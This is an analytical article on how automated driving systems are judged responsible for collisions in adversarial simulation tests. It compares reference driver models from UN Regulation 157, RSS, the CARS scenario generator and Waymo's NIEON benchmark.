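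A rule based on traffic law is harder for a program to apply. A law against lane changes that endanger others contains no number for the program to check, so a developer has to supply one. One possible source is Regulation 157, which limits an automated car's own lane changes. Where traffic makes it necessary, the car may force an approaching vehicle to brake, but at no more than 3 metres per second squared. The car must also leave a gap at least as long as the distance it travels in one second. If the approaching vehicle starts braking 0.4 seconds after the automated car begins to cross the line, these limits require an initial gap of about 31 metres in the motorway example: 2 metres for the delay, 4.2 for braking and 25 for the remaining gap.

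By that measure, both cut-ins are far too short, and the attacker is at fault in all three crashes. A developer who discarded every crash where the attacker was at fault would lose the 10-metre cut-in, which exposes a slow ADS. The rule can also wrongly blame the ego vehicle, because a breach may not have caused the crash. If an attacker rams the doors of an ego vehicle driving 2 km/h over the speed limit, the ego vehicle has broken the law, but its speeding hardly explains the collision.

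Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of driving rules, replaces the wording of traffic law with distances. It sets a minimum gap along the road, whose formula appeared in the discussion of AuthSim, and a similar minimum distance sideways. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, so cars in neighbouring lanes may drive side by side.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), who has to act depends on which distance falls below its minimum last, the gap along the road or the sideways distance. If the ego vehicle comes up behind a slower car in its own lane, the sideways distance is already too short, so the danger begins when the gap along the road also becomes too short, and the ego vehicle has to brake. In a cut-in, the gap along the road is already too short when the attacker starts to move across, so the danger begins when the sideways distance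 also becomes too short. Under RSS, the car that cut in is at fault.

Both cut-ins leave a gap well below the 48-metre minimum calculated earlier for the motorway example, so under RSS the attacker is at fault in both. The attacker would be equally at fault for cutting in at 40 metres, even if the ADS then did nothing for eight seconds before hitting it.

Developers can avoid this result by using RSS to define how the ego vehicle should respond, as Corso and colleagues did for pedestrians. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a simulated driver that follows RSS and slows down as soon as both distances are too short. In the motorway example, the distance along the road is too short from the start, so this driver begins to brake when the attacker gets too close sideways. Developers can then check whether this reference driver would have crashed.

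### Putting a reference driver in the ego vehicle

Xiao and colleagues make that question the definition of an attributable collision. For a scenario s, let C_ADS(s) be 1 if the ego vehicle collides with the ADS in control and 0 if it does not. Let C_ref(s) be the same for the reference driver. The collision is attributable to the ADS if:

C_ADS(s) = 1 and C_ref(s) = 0

The definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened with a different driver. To apply it, a developer takes a scenario in which the ADS crashed and reruns it with the reference driver controlling the ego vehicle. If the reference driver also crashes, the developer excludes the collision.

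When a reference driver is run through the same scenario to judge whether the ADS was at fault, the verdict can depend partly on when the reference driver takes over. Suppose the ADS was driving too fast before the attacker cut in. If the reference driver takes over at the cut-in, it inherits that speed and may crash as well, which clears the ADS of its earlier mistake. If it drives from the beginning, it may reach the attacker a second later and never meet the danger, yet appear to have avoided the crash by skill.

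Testers also choose whether the attacker repeats its recorded path in the second run or reacts to the reference driver. Repeating the path makes the comparison cleaner but tends to favour the reference driver, because the search tuned that path to the ADS.

### The two drivers in Regulation 157

Annex 3 of Regulation 157 describes two reference drivers for deciding whether a competent and careful human could have prevented a crash. Both drivers can brake but not steer. The annex covers three situations: a cut-in, a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and a car ahead that changes lane and reveals an obstacle.

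In the Japanese model, which the regulation calls "performance model 1", the simulated driver notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since cars normally wander up to that distance. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

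The Fuzzy Safety Model, "performance model 2", can brake gently and early. It first checks whether the other car's rear is ahead of the ego vehicle's front, whether that car is moving towards the ego vehicle's path, and whether the ego vehicle is faster. It then compares the time the other car needs to cover the sideways distance between the vehicles with the time the ego vehicle needs to pass it completely, plus 0.1 seconds. If the sideways movement would take less time, the paths may cross.

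The model then calculates two measures between 0 and 1. The proactive measure (PFS) is high when the ego vehicle could not stop in time if the other car braked as hard as possible. The critical measure (CFS) is high when the vehicles would collide even if the other car held its speed. Each measure is 1 below an "unsafe" distance, 0 above a "safe" distance, and decreases linearly between them.

Let v be the ego vehicle's speed, u the other car's speed and τ the reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The model assumes comfortable braking of 4 metres per second squared and maximum braking of 6 for the ego vehicle, and maximum braking of 7 for the other car. The distances for the proactive measure are:

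d_unsafe = vτ + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

d_safe = vτ + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

The model subtracts 2 metres from the actual gap before comparing it with these distances. For the critical measure, if the ego vehicle is driving at a steady speed, they are:

d_unsafe = (v − u)τ + (v − u)²/(2 × 6)

d_safe = (v − u)τ + (v − u)²/(2 × 4)

If only the proactive measure (PFS) is above zero, the model brakes at 4 × PFS metres per second squared. If the critical measure (CFS) is above zero, it brakes at 4 + 2 × CFS, so it reaches 6 metres per second squared only in an emergency. The braking starts after the reaction time and increases by at most 12.65 metres per second squared each second. With this limit on jerk, full braking takes almost half a second to build up.

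Neither driver model can avoid the side attack. The fuzzy model does not react to a car alongside because that car's rear is not ahead of the ego vehicle's front. The Japanese model can only brake, and its delays total 1.15 seconds, longer than the 0.9 seconds the attacker needed to reach the ego vehicle's doors in the earlier calculation. The ADS is therefore never held responsible for the crash, even if the lane on its other side was empty.

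The regulation requires more of the ADS than this, because the system has to detect a vehicle beside it and, if necessary, adjust its speed or its position in the lane. According to Annex 3, an automated system may also be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. A developer who uses the reference driver to discard side attacks should therefore check separately whether the ego vehicle had room to move away.

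### The cut-ins and AuthSim's boundary region

The following calculations apply the models' published settings to the motorway example and do not appear in Regulation 157 or the AuthSim paper. Suppose first that the fuzzy driver notices the attacker only when the attacker reaches the lane line. The gap shrinks by 3.75 metres during the reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and by another 2.1 metres while braking builds up to 6 metres per second squared. It shrinks by a further 1.1 metres while full braking removes the remaining closing speed of 3.6 metres per second. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 7 metres.

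With a 10-metre gap, the critical measure is zero and the proactive measure is 1, so the model starts with comfortable braking. Even if it never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, it needs only 7.6 metres to avoid the crash. With a 5-metre gap, it has 1.25 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the attacker at a closing speed of about 4.6 metres per second. An ADS that crashes after both cut-ins is therefore responsible only for the crash at 10 metres.

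In this example, AuthSim's boundary region, where its designers want the attacker to drive, runs from 3.1 to 5.5 metres. All of it is below 7 metres, so by this calculation the reference driver would crash after any cut-in there, and none of those collisions would count against the ADS.

However, both models can react before the attacker reaches the line, and how much earlier depends on how the attacker changes lanes. In this example, both cars are 1.85 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and each starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. In a steady five-second lane change, the attacker moves sideways at 0.7 metres per second and reaches the line in 1.2 seconds. If it swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it gets there in 0.64 seconds. The table shows the smallest gap at the line from which each reference driver could have avoided a crash. These gaps are for an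 ego vehicle that has not yet slowed down, as in the run where the ADS failed to react.

| Attacker's movement | Fuzzy model | Japanese model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver notices only at the line | 7.0–7.6 m | 8.4–8.8 m |
| Hard swerve | 4.4–5.0 m | 7.3–7.7 m |
| Steady five-second lane change | 1.1–1.8 m | 5.2–5.6 m |

The fuzzy model's ranges run from full to comfortable braking. The Japanese model's ranges depend on whether the car already slows a little when the driver lifts off the accelerator. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* describes a version in which it does.

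After a hard swerve, the fuzzy driver can avoid a collision only in roughly the last half metre to metre of AuthSim's boundary region. After a steady lane change, it can avoid one anywhere in the region, while the Japanese driver can avoid one almost nowhere in it. An ADS that crashed after a gentle cut-in at 4 metres would therefore be responsible under the regulation's fuzzy driver model but not under its Japanese driver model.

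AuthSim's attacker has only coarse steering commands, so the swerve is probably the closest comparison. Its average crash also began at a much higher closing speed than in this example, estimated earlier at 9.6 metres per second with a cut-in distance of 7.22 metres. At that speed, the fuzzy driver needs about 17 metres if it detects the attacker at the line and about 12 after a hard swerve. Both distances exceed 7.22 metres, so the average "valid" AuthSim collision would not be attributable to the ADS unless the attackers changed lanes gently.

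This does not mean that an ADS may ignore short cut-ins. Apart from the two models, Regulation 157 contains a binding formula for them. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than:

(v − u)/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The time is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres beyond the line. The rule applies only if the car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the motorway example, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres, so an ADS has to handle some attackers within AuthSim's boundary region. But the rule doesn't cover an attacker that cuts in at 10 metres and then brakes. The regulation's rule on braking vehicles doesn't cover it either, because it makes an exception when a cut-in has just made the gap too short, so the ADS has only the general duty to minimise risk.

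### Do the reference drivers behave like careful people?

The Japanese and fuzzy models give different results, so at least one must poorly represent what a careful driver can do. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both against real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes after cut-ins from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads for two years. In each case, the driver avoided a crash by braking.

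Olleja and colleagues reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video and radar recordings. They removed each driver's evasive braking, kept the car at a steady speed from that point, and used each model to determine when it would brake. The other car repeated its original path. The Japanese model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. The fuzzy model avoided this problem by braking much earlier than the drivers did, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. The researchers conclude that the Japanese model does not seem competent and careful and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful.

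The fuzzy model's formulas support their suspicion. In the motorway example, the proactive measure is 1 at any gap below about 55 metres. If a slower car 50 metres ahead in the next lane drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane at 14 centimetres per second, its sideways movement would take slightly less time than the ego vehicle needs to pass it. The model would then brake at 4 metres per second squared, although the other driver may only be correcting their position within the lane.

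A driver model that brakes too readily avoids more crashes than a person would, so more of the ADS's collisions are attributed to the ADS. A model that braked for every nearby car would avoid almost every collision, and the attribution test would never count the needless braking against it. This matters for Xiao and colleagues, who use the fuzzy model as their main reference. The Japanese model has the opposite bias, since any crash it fails to avoid is not attributed to the ADS.

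The sample is also biased because the study used only near-crashes, in which the human driver avoided a collision. Equally careful drivers might have crashed in some of these cases, so the Japanese model's three crashes do not prove that it is worse than a typical careful driver. The study also excluded drivers who steered away and events involving distraction. This suits models of attentive drivers who can only brake, but it leaves few cases. The timing results are more informative than the crash count because the models brake at different times from the human drivers across the sample.

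The argument for the fuzzy model is based on how a careful driver should behave. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes it as a model of defensive driving, in which a person slows down comfortably early on to avoid braking harshly later. On this view, the model is not wrong to brake earlier than the volunteers did, since a driver who ends up in a near-crash may not have been especially careful. This reasonably answers part of the criticism, but it does not explain why a careful driver should brake for a car that stays in its lane.

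The model's designers had compared it with ordinary motorway traffic filmed by a drone, but Olleja and colleagues found no earlier test of either model on crashes or near-crashes. They also note that the regulation gives no reasons for the Japanese model's settings, although the Japanese car manufacturers' association has published some background. They want future validation to cover each type of situation and use several measures of safety.

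Researchers still use the fuzzy model. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) used it to grade how much difficulty real assisted lane changes caused for the car behind. It notes that drivers temporarily accept smaller safety margins after a lane change, so their actual braking may differ from the simulation. This is another reason to treat the model's output as a standard chosen by regulators rather than a prediction of what a person would do.

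### What the UN regulations now require

The current version of Regulation 157 belongs to its "01 series", which entered into force on 4 January 2023 and includes both reference driver models. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Annex 3 separates preventable from unpreventable crashes by the simulated performance of a competent and careful driver, but states only that "guidance can be taken" from the two models.

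Later amendments do not seem to have changed this approach. Those to the 01 series listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, cover matters such as data recording and transitional provisions. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those that a UN meeting in June 2026 might modify. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the meeting amended roughly 90 regulations to keep them applicable to vehicles with an ADS. That purpose gives no reason to expect new driver models, but a manufacturer seeking approval should check the amended text.

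The same meeting adopted a much wider regulation for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185. It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries, and is not limited to lane keeping on motorways. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements. The United States, Canada and China supported them under the agreement that does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

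The reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. An official of the UN working party told AFP, which supplied The Korea Herald's article, that he expected January 2027, while WAM gave a date about a month after adoption. January 2027 looks more likely for Regulation 185, because the text was still a draft regulation, open to objections from countries, in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July.

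The new rules also use the competent and careful driver as their standard, but are less specific about how to apply it and set no fixed performance metrics. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers must demonstrate at least this level of safety through a documented safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

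Regulators have been working on guidance about what the standard means in practice. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could use a reference driver, an analysis of behaviour or both, and no approach would be presumed better. The wider guidance was due to go before the UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

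This flexibility makes sense for junctions and city streets, which neither of Regulation 157's models was designed for. But two manufacturers could run the same scenarios, choose different reference drivers and report very different numbers of attributable collisions. In the motorway example with a steady lane change, the shortest avoidable cut-in is less than 2 metres for the fuzzy driver and more than 5 metres for the Japanese one.

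## Generating collisions and checking responsibility: the CARS experiments

Xiao and colleagues developed their definition of an attributable collision alongside CARS (Context-Aware, Responsibility-attributed Scenario generation), a program they released in May 2026. CARS causes collisions in simulated traffic, then replays each one with a reference driver in place of the ADS. By their count, 88.7% of its collisions on city streets are attributable to the ADS, about twice the share of the best rival generator.

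### How CARS produces and checks a collision

CARS starts from recorded city traffic in nuScenes and advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, a classifier scores how likely each vehicle around the ego vehicle is to be the attacker. The score is based on 13 numbers, such as the gap, the closing speed, the sideways distance and the change in distance over the last five steps. A new vehicle becomes the attacker only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, or half a second. Without this delay, the role could jump between two cars before either had created any danger. The attacker changes in 12% to 16% of runs. In test scenes with a labelled attacker, the classifier ranked that vehicle first 83.0% of the time and in the top three 97.8% of the time.

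A diffusion model then generates candidate accelerations and turning rates for the attacker over the next two seconds, given the map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles. For each tenth of a second, it produces a mixture of eight bell curves (a Gaussian mixture). Suppose half the drivers in some situation brake at 2 metres per second squared and the other half accelerate at the same rate. A single bell curve would peak at zero, which no driver chooses, whereas a mixture can peak at both of the real choices.

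Reinforcement learning then tunes this model in closed-loop simulation. With simplified symbols, the attacker's reward is:

R = w₁ × R_progress + w₂ × R_side + w₃ × R_closing + R_hit − λ

R_progress is the share of the distance along the road that the attacker has closed over a short period. R_side is highest when the attacker's sideways distance to the ego vehicle is small and still shrinking, and R_closing measures how fast it shrinks. R_hit is a bonus for a collision, λ is a time penalty, and the w's are weights.

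After a collision, CARS replays the scenario. The attacker repeats its path exactly, and the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, but a reference driver can slow the ego vehicle down. If slowing down prevents the collision, the original one counts as a failure of the ADS. The main reference driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model from Regulation 157. The Japanese model and a driver based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) serve as cross-checks.

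The project's website states this rule backwards, saying that CARS keeps a scenario only if the reference driver still crashes. This is probably a mistake, because the formula in the paper and all the published percentages use the opposite rule. The website also lists the paper as under review and links to the code.

### Results on city streets

CARS caused 408 collisions in the nuScenes scenes. The fuzzy driver avoided 362 of them (88.7%). All three reference drivers avoided 73.8%, and only nine collisions (2.2%) were avoided by none of the three. The table compares CARS with three other generators, whose collision counts are calculated from the published number and share of attributable collisions for each.

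| Generator | Collisions | Avoided by fuzzy driver | Avoided by Japanese driver | Avoided by RSS driver | Time steps outside motion limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | about 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |

SafeSim, which also uses a diffusion model, is the best of the rivals, but its share is based on only 13 avoided collisions out of about 29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 62%. CARS is still clearly ahead, but its share could easily be one and a half times or three times SafeSim's, rather than about twice. Bezier-CAT is a rule-based program that Xiao and colleagues modelled on CAT, so its poor result is weak evidence about CAT itself.

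STRIVE's 7.3% is surprisingly low, given that Rempe and colleagues found a safe path for 86.8% of the crashes it caused with their rule-based planner. But STRIVE's own search could steer the ego vehicle and use hindsight, while the fuzzy driver can only brake, and only after a delay. The ego vehicle's original driver probably also differed between the two tests. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that 93% of STRIVE's crashes were physically unavoidable.

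Other evidence also suggests that STRIVE's attackers leave little time to brake. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares STRIVE's crashes with reconstructions of real ones. In the real crashes, braking grew stronger over the last four seconds before impact, whereas STRIVE's attackers mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. This comparison is not fully independent of CARS, because Xintao Yan co-wrote both papers.

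The last column of the table shows what Xiao and colleagues call infeasibility. A time step counts as infeasible if the attacker's acceleration or braking exceeds 7 metres per second squared, its jerk exceeds 12.65 metres per second cubed, or its sideways acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared. These limits are stricter than what a car can physically do. The jerk limit matches the rate at which the Japanese driver's braking builds up, but a real driver can brake more abruptly. The hard swerve at 4 metres per second squared in the earlier examples would also count as infeasible, although a car can do it on a dry road. STRIVE's attackers had an average peak acceleration of 6.1 metres per second squared, which is within the limit, so their 36% infeasibility probably reflects rough driving more than impossible driving. Bezier-CAT's average peak of 29 is impossible for an ordinary car.

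CARS does best when both tests are combined. Of its 362 attributable collisions, 352 stayed within the motion limits throughout. STRIVE had three such collisions, and SafeSim and Bezier-CAT had none. A developer can raise any generator's share of attributable collisions to 100% by discarding the crashes that the reference driver fails to avoid, so the number of usable crashes left matters more than the share. The paper doesn't report how many runs or how much computing time each generator took, or whether the same ADS drove the ego vehicle every time, and a developer would need this information to compare the generators fairly on that number.

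### What produces the high share?

As printed, the CARS reward function encourages the attacker to approach and hit the ego vehicle, and no term depends on what the reference driver would have done. The reward therefore leaves out responsibility, although CARS, according to its abstract, "integrates responsibility attribution directly into adversarial scenario generation".

For example, an attacker that steers into the ego vehicle's doors gets points for a small sideways distance, more points for closing in, and the collision bonus. It gets this full reward even though the developer then discards the crash because the fuzzy driver can't avoid it. As printed, the reward has the same weakness as the contact bonuses that led other attackers to learn to ram.

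An experiment with a simpler attacker confirms that the reward isn't the explanation. Xiao and colleagues kept the reward but replaced the mixture of eight bell curves with a single one. The attributable share fell from 88.7% to 45.2%, and the time outside the motion limits rose from 0.04% to 27.4%. Average peak acceleration also rose, from 2.3 to 3.8 metres per second squared.

This suggests that the high share comes mostly from the attackers' gentle driving. The mixture model learned from recorded traffic, and its attackers still drive much like ordinary traffic after the tuning, so a driver who brakes usually has time to respond. But the printed method does not guarantee that the attackers will keep driving this way. Although the training algorithm limits the size of each adjustment, the reward does not penalise the attacker for drifting away from recorded driving, so different weights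 or longer training might bring the ramming back.

The experiment also produced little data, since the simpler attacker caused only about 62 collisions. Xiao and colleagues repeated the CARS runs with seven random seeds and got stable results, but they used the same trained attacker each time, so the effect of retraining it on the share is unknown. They also report no runs without the classifier or without the tuning, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

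A high share can also come from a weak ADS. An ADS that never braked would run into every slower vehicle ahead of it, and the fuzzy driver would avoid nearly all of those crashes. The generator would then score close to 100% even with simple scenarios. As an ADS improves, it stops failing in easy situations and crashes only in harder ones, where the fuzzy driver is also more likely to crash.

The ADS in the main experiment was a diffusion model of the same general kind as the attacker, and it seems to have failed in easy situations. Of the 362 attributable collisions, 35.6% were "easy", 57.2% were "medium" and only 7.2% were "hard", meaning that the fuzzy driver needed close to its maximum braking. The fuzzy driver's closest approach to the attacker in these scenarios averaged 3.8 metres, which is a comfortable margin on a city street.

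The paper's diversity score measures only how evenly the collisions are spread over the three levels, so it doesn't show this. CARS scores 0.798, and the simpler attacker scores 0.797 with almost exactly the reverse distribution, 35.7% hard and 7.1% easy.

The attributable share hardly changed when Xiao and colleagues put other planners in the ego vehicle. It was 87.8% with a simpler diffusion planner and 86.0% with CTG, a diffusion model originally built to simulate traffic. This shows that the attacker doesn't depend on one particular planner, but none of the three is a full driving system like Apollo. The collision counts varied much more, from 408 with the original planner to about 315 with CTG and 180 with the simpler planner. If the number of runs was the same, the simpler planner crashed less than half as often as the original but had nearly the same share, so the share is unsuitable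 for grading an ADS.

### The replay may count braking twice

The replay calculates the ego vehicle's speed at each moment as:

v(t) = max(0, v_orig(t) − Δv(t))

v_orig is the speed recorded when the ADS was driving, and Δv is the total speed that the reference driver's braking has removed so far. The formula works well if the ADS didn't brake in the original run. If it did, v_orig already includes that braking, and the formula subtracts the reference driver's braking as well. For example, if the ADS and a fuzzy driver each braked at 6 metres per second squared, the car would slow at 12, twice the fuzzy driver's limit.

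The motorway example shows how this can change the verdict. The attacker reaches the lane line 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and holds its speed, so the gap shrinks at 5 metres per second. If the ADS starts braking 0.4 seconds later at 4 metres per second squared, it has 3 metres left but needs 3.1, so it hits the attacker at about 1 metre per second. The fuzzy driver would hit the attacker at about 4.6 metres per second if it detects the attacker only at the line, so this crash should not count against the ADS.

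In the replay, however, the ego vehicle starts with the ADS's braking and adds the fuzzy driver's after 0.75 seconds. Its total deceleration reaches 8 metres per second squared, and it misses the attacker by about 40 centimetres. The replay therefore classifies the crash as the ADS's fault, even though the reference driver could not have avoided it. This happens because the ADS reacted faster than the reference driver.

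The error can also favour the ADS. If the ADS accelerated before the crash, the ego vehicle also accelerates in the replay, which partly cancels the reference driver's braking. The inherited speeding described earlier may be a more common problem, because the ego vehicle keeps its recorded speed until the reference driver brakes.

How much this affects the 88.7% depends on how often and how hard the ADS braked before its crashes, which the paper doesn't report. If the ADS braked little, as the many easy collisions suggest, the effect could be small. The cross-checks can't show how large it is, because the same formula applies to all three reference drivers. The published code might also differ from the printed formula. Anyone with access to the recorded runs could check by counting the replays in which the ego vehicle braked harder than the reference driver model specified. A cleaner replay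 would ignore the ADS's braking once the danger begins and apply only the reference driver's.

### What the lower bound covers

Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided. For any one collision, let each of these terms be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no:

(fuzzy driver avoids it) ≤ (some driver who only brakes can avoid it) ≤ (some driver can avoid it)

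The fuzzy driver only brakes, so any collision it avoids can be avoided by braking alone. It avoided 88.7% of the 408 collisions, so at least that share was avoidable. This reasoning doesn't rely on statistical inference and would hold for any set of collisions.

The car in the replay has to move as a real car could. Xiao and colleagues state this condition when they restrict the comparison to drivers who respect certain limits on the vehicle's motion. A replay that adds up two drivers' braking can exceed those limits, and then its success doesn't show that any real driver could have avoided the crash. Even when the total stays within the limits, as it would if the ADS braked at 2 metres per second squared and the fuzzy driver at 4, the replay shows only that the crash was avoidable, not that the fuzzy driver would have avoided it.

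The bound also counts a crash as avoidable if any possible driver, even a perfect one, could have avoided it, so a careful human might have avoided fewer than 88.7% of the crashes. With the Japanese driver as the standard, the share is nine percentage points lower.

Xiao and colleagues also say that the figure is exact for crashes that braking alone could prevent, if three assumptions hold. One is that the fuzzy driver avoids every crash that any braking could avoid. This is false for the motorway cut-in, where instant braking needs a gap of only 3.1 metres to avoid a crash and the fuzzy driver may need about 7. The claim of exactness therefore fails, but the figure is still a lower bound because that result doesn't depend on this assumption.

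### Motorways, roundabouts and drivers who cannot steer

Xiao and colleagues also tested the attacker they had trained on nuScenes in two kinds of traffic that were not in its training data. The fuzzy driver avoided 76.4% of 470 collisions on Chinese motorways, taken from the AD4CHE drone recordings, and 57.5% of 927 at a German roundabout, taken from the RounD dataset. They refitted the classifier that selects the attacker, using labelled examples from each dataset, but did not retrain the attacker itself. A developer using CARS on a new type of road would also need such labels.

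Even at the roundabout, the attackers broke the motion limits in only 2.32% of time steps. The lower share of collisions avoided there may reflect the reference driver as much as the attacks, because danger at a roundabout often comes from the side and none of the three reference drivers can steer. The Japanese and RSS drivers avoided 52.0% and 70.7% of collisions, respectively. Some of the roughly 390 roundabout collisions that the fuzzy driver failed to avoid may have been easy to escape by steering. If so, a developer who discards them misses real ADS failures.

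Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts are most reliable for conflicts along the road and that a driver who only brakes has fewer ways to escape a sideways conflict. They also note that CARS controls one attacker at a time, so it can't test coordinated attacks, and that the only road users in their evaluation were vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists would need their own movement limits and responsibility rules.

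The attacker's fixed path is another simplification, and it tends to favour the reference driver. If the reference driver slows slightly early on, the attacker may miss, whereas an attacker that could react might slow down too and try again. The fixed path is realistic in that real drivers seldom chase another car, but the recorded attacker also can't brake when it notices danger, as real drivers do in the crashes studied by Peng and colleagues.

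Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid part of this problem by fixing the attacker's path before working out the ego vehicle's response. Their program plans the attack against an ego vehicle that hasn't reacted yet, and the response may take account of the attacker only from the moment the attack begins. When they instead let the attacker adapt to the ego vehicle's response, it chased the ego vehicle, cut in and braked to a standstill. Because their attacker never adapts to the driver under test, a developer can replay the same attack with the ADS and with a reference driver without giving either one an advantage.

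## What collisions caused by the other vehicle still show

CARS excludes a collision if the reference driver crashes too. Some developers apply a broader filter and discard every collision that the attacker caused, as the 2024 version of *DynNPC* did. This also removes evidence that developers need, because drivers on real roads run red lights and cut in without looking, and a good ADS should avoid many of the resulting crashes and make others less severe. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to avoid a collision if it safely can, whoever created the danger.

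### Waymo's replays of fatal crashes

Waymo has published several studies of how its ADS responds to other people's mistakes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated the ADS in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of these crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the reconstructions.

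The researchers called the driver who made the first surprising move the initiator, and the driver who had to react the responder. These roles don't always match legal fault. After leaving out vehicles unlike Waymo's minivan and roads where its service couldn't drive, they had 91 roles in 72 crashes. In each simulation, the ADS took over one role and approached the scene in its own way, with the timing adjusted so that it still met the other vehicle. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, later broke down the results:

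| Outcome for Waymo's ADS | As initiator | As responder |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, no emergency manoeuvre | 52 | 20 |
| No collision after hard braking or steering | 0 | 12 |
| Collision at a junction | 0 | 4 |
| Other vehicle hit it from behind | 0 | 3 |

If the researchers had discarded the crashes that the other driver started, they would have kept only the 52 initiator simulations, all of which the ADS got through without an emergency manoeuvre. Those simulations are useful evidence that the ADS doesn't repeat human drivers' mistakes, but all 16 tests of its emergency braking and steering came from the responder role.

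Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reported that the ADS avoided or mitigated all the crashes except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The ADS avoided the collision in 84 simulations and made it less severe in four.

### An attentive driver as the standard

Avoiding 12 of 16 collisions is hard to judge without a comparison. The original drivers are a poor comparison because police reported that many of them were impaired. Scanlon and colleagues therefore reran the 16 emergencies with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) published this work through SAE International, but Waymo had released it with the same figures in 2022, so the results describe software that is now several years old.

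NIEON's reaction time increases linearly with the time between the first surprising sign and the moment the danger has become clear. Analysts mark both moments, and the line is fitted to data from attentive human drivers. The model then brakes, taking 0.28 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared. Unlike the models in Regulation 157, it can also swerve. The simulator runs braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best outcome.

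NIEON also brakes harder than those models. In the motorway example, if NIEON started braking 0.75 seconds after the attacker reached the lane line, it would need a gap of about 5.9 metres, compared with about 7 for the fuzzy driver.

In the 16 emergencies, Waymo's ADS prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The ADS reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across the ego vehicle's path, and in three of them NIEON had not started to brake or steer before the impact. The ADS did better mainly because it reacted earlier.

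A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. Waymo was also reporting on its own product, using a simulator and reference driver it had built. Some of its choices worked against the ADS, such as giving NIEON the best of three manoeuvres and simulating unusually slow computing times for the ADS. But Scanlon and colleagues did not try to describe NIEON in full, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the test.

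NIEON also takes over at whatever speed the ADS was driving. In one case this made the estimated injury risk slightly higher than in the original crash, because the ADS was driving at the speed limit and the human driver had been just below it. The comparison therefore covers only the emergency reaction and doesn't show whether the ADS approached the scene sensibly.

### Thirteen thousand emergencies that others began

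Waymo uses the same reference driver to help decide whether new software is ready for the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the test the company ran before starting driverless services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The test had more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a surprising move by another road user, and 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists.

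The researchers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. This stops good results with crossing cars from hiding bad results with cyclists.

The ADS passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions for either driver. Waymo also sets the pass mark by choosing how quickly NIEON reacts. It chose faster reactions for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which made the standard stricter.

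The standard an ADS must meet can also shift with the ADS's own behaviour. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated collisions than its predecessor because it braked early instead of passing close to the pedestrian. It still met the standard, partly because its different behaviour changed when NIEON began to react. Kusano and colleagues considered the new behaviour more cautious, which seems fair, but a change for the worse could also affect both the ADS and NIEON.

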